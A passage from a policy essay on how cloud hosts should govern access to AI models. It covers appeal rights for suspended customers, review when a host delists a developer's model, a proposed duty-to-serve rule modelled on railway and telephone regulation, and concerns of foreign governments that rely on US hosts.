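Customers who lose access also need protection. In ordinary cases, a host could give notice before it suspends an account. In an emergency, it would suspend first, give reasons within a day, and have a different person review the decision within three days. A customer that lost this review could appeal to an outside body. The host could also offer a weaker model in the meantime, much as Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8.

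None of the hosts' terms promises anything like this for AI models. The software vendor might have to explain to the insurer why its product stopped working, without knowing the reason itself.

Hosts can fairly object that giving reasons for enforcement helps attackers. If AWS told the fraud ring that it had noticed 20 accounts using the same template, the ring would vary the template. AWS could instead name the rule at issue and the dates of the suspect requests, and show the technical evidence only to the outside reviewer. This would give an honest vendor enough information to find the employee or client responsible. The ring would still learn something, but it already learns a good deal by seeing which of its accounts stay open.

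Reviewing appeals looks manageable for a large host. If half of the roughly 1,000 customers wrongly flagged in the earlier screening example appealed and each case took two hours, one person could review them all in about six months. The fraud ring might appeal too, but it would probably rather not explain its business to a person.

Developers would need a similar procedure if a host delisted their models. Requiring the host to publish its reasons would help, because outsiders could then compare how it treated a competitor's model with how it treated its own. The review would have to be quick, since a developer has more to lose from a delay than most customers.

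### A duty to serve all comers

Antimonopoly scholars worry that a few cloud companies can refuse service to almost anyone. Ramzanali proposes a rule that would bar these companies from discriminating in access, price or quality between similar customers who want "lawful and reasonable use". They would have to publish their policies on denying service. They also couldn't favour some customers when supply was short, which would address the fear that Amazon might quietly give OpenAI new chips before Anthropic.

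The idea comes from the regulation of older utilities. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required US railways to charge reasonable prices, publish them and treat customers fairly, and Congress applied similar rules to telephone companies in 1934. Courts have been less sympathetic to such duties in recent decades, so Ramzanali wants Congress to pass a new law.

The rule would limit hosts' freedom to refuse service, which the leverage argument depends on. AWS could still suspend the fraud ring, because fraud is illegal. It would be harder for a host to refuse lawful uses that it considers dangerous. AWS forbids police forces to use its face-comparison feature in most investigations, even where the law allows it. Someone who asks Claude detailed questions about a pathogen may not be breaking any law either. The host would have to argue that these uses were unreasonable, and a regulator or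 court would have to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

A duty to serve could also shift the burden of going to court. When AWS suspended Parler, Parler had to ask a judge to restore its service, and the judge refused. Under a duty to serve, AWS might have had to defend the suspension. That would protect unpopular customers, but it could also make hosts hesitate to suspend dangerous ones.

One way to reduce the conflict is to apply the duty to servers and storage but not to frontier models. AWS would have to rent computers to a customer that Anthropic had barred from Claude. The customer could run an open-weight model on them, but it could probably do that on a smaller cloud anyway. Anthropic could still choose its partners for Mythos 5. If the duty covered models too, Anthropic and its hosts would need to explain why a large bank qualified and a small hospital with the same need did not.

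Under this duty, a host couldn't withhold computing from Anthropic just to please the Pentagon, though it would still have to obey a lawful order. It also couldn't threaten to withhold computing from a developer that had abandoned its safety commitments, unless the law treated abandoning them as unreasonable use. Supporters of the leverage argument would want the statute to include that exception. Ramzanali's plan doesn't rule out all controls, since it includes identity checks on customers.

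### Dependence on American hosts

Governments outside the United States have their own reasons to resist these proposals. A European health ministry that used Claude through AWS could have its employees' prompts sent to a US agency under a duty to report. It would also worry about a repeat of the June 2026 order, which cut off every user abroad without warning or a right of appeal.

Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that oversight through compute providers might make it harder for US companies to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. They suggested that industry privacy standards could help build trust, but called for more research on how to persuade other countries to adopt the scheme.

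Hosts could send reports about a foreign customer to a regulator in the customer's country, and that regulator would decide what to pass on. Countries could also recognise each other's checks, so that a customer approved in Germany wouldn't need separate approval in the United States. Ansari notes that no country can build mutual recognition alone.

These arrangements would help with routine enforcement, but an American host would still have to obey an American order in an emergency. A government that found this unacceptable could use a host outside US control or run an open-weight model on its own machines. Most governments that did so would have ordinary reasons, such as keeping hospitals running. But a capable state that wanted to misuse a model would then be running it itself, and Ansari found none of the twenty mechanisms adequate in that situation.
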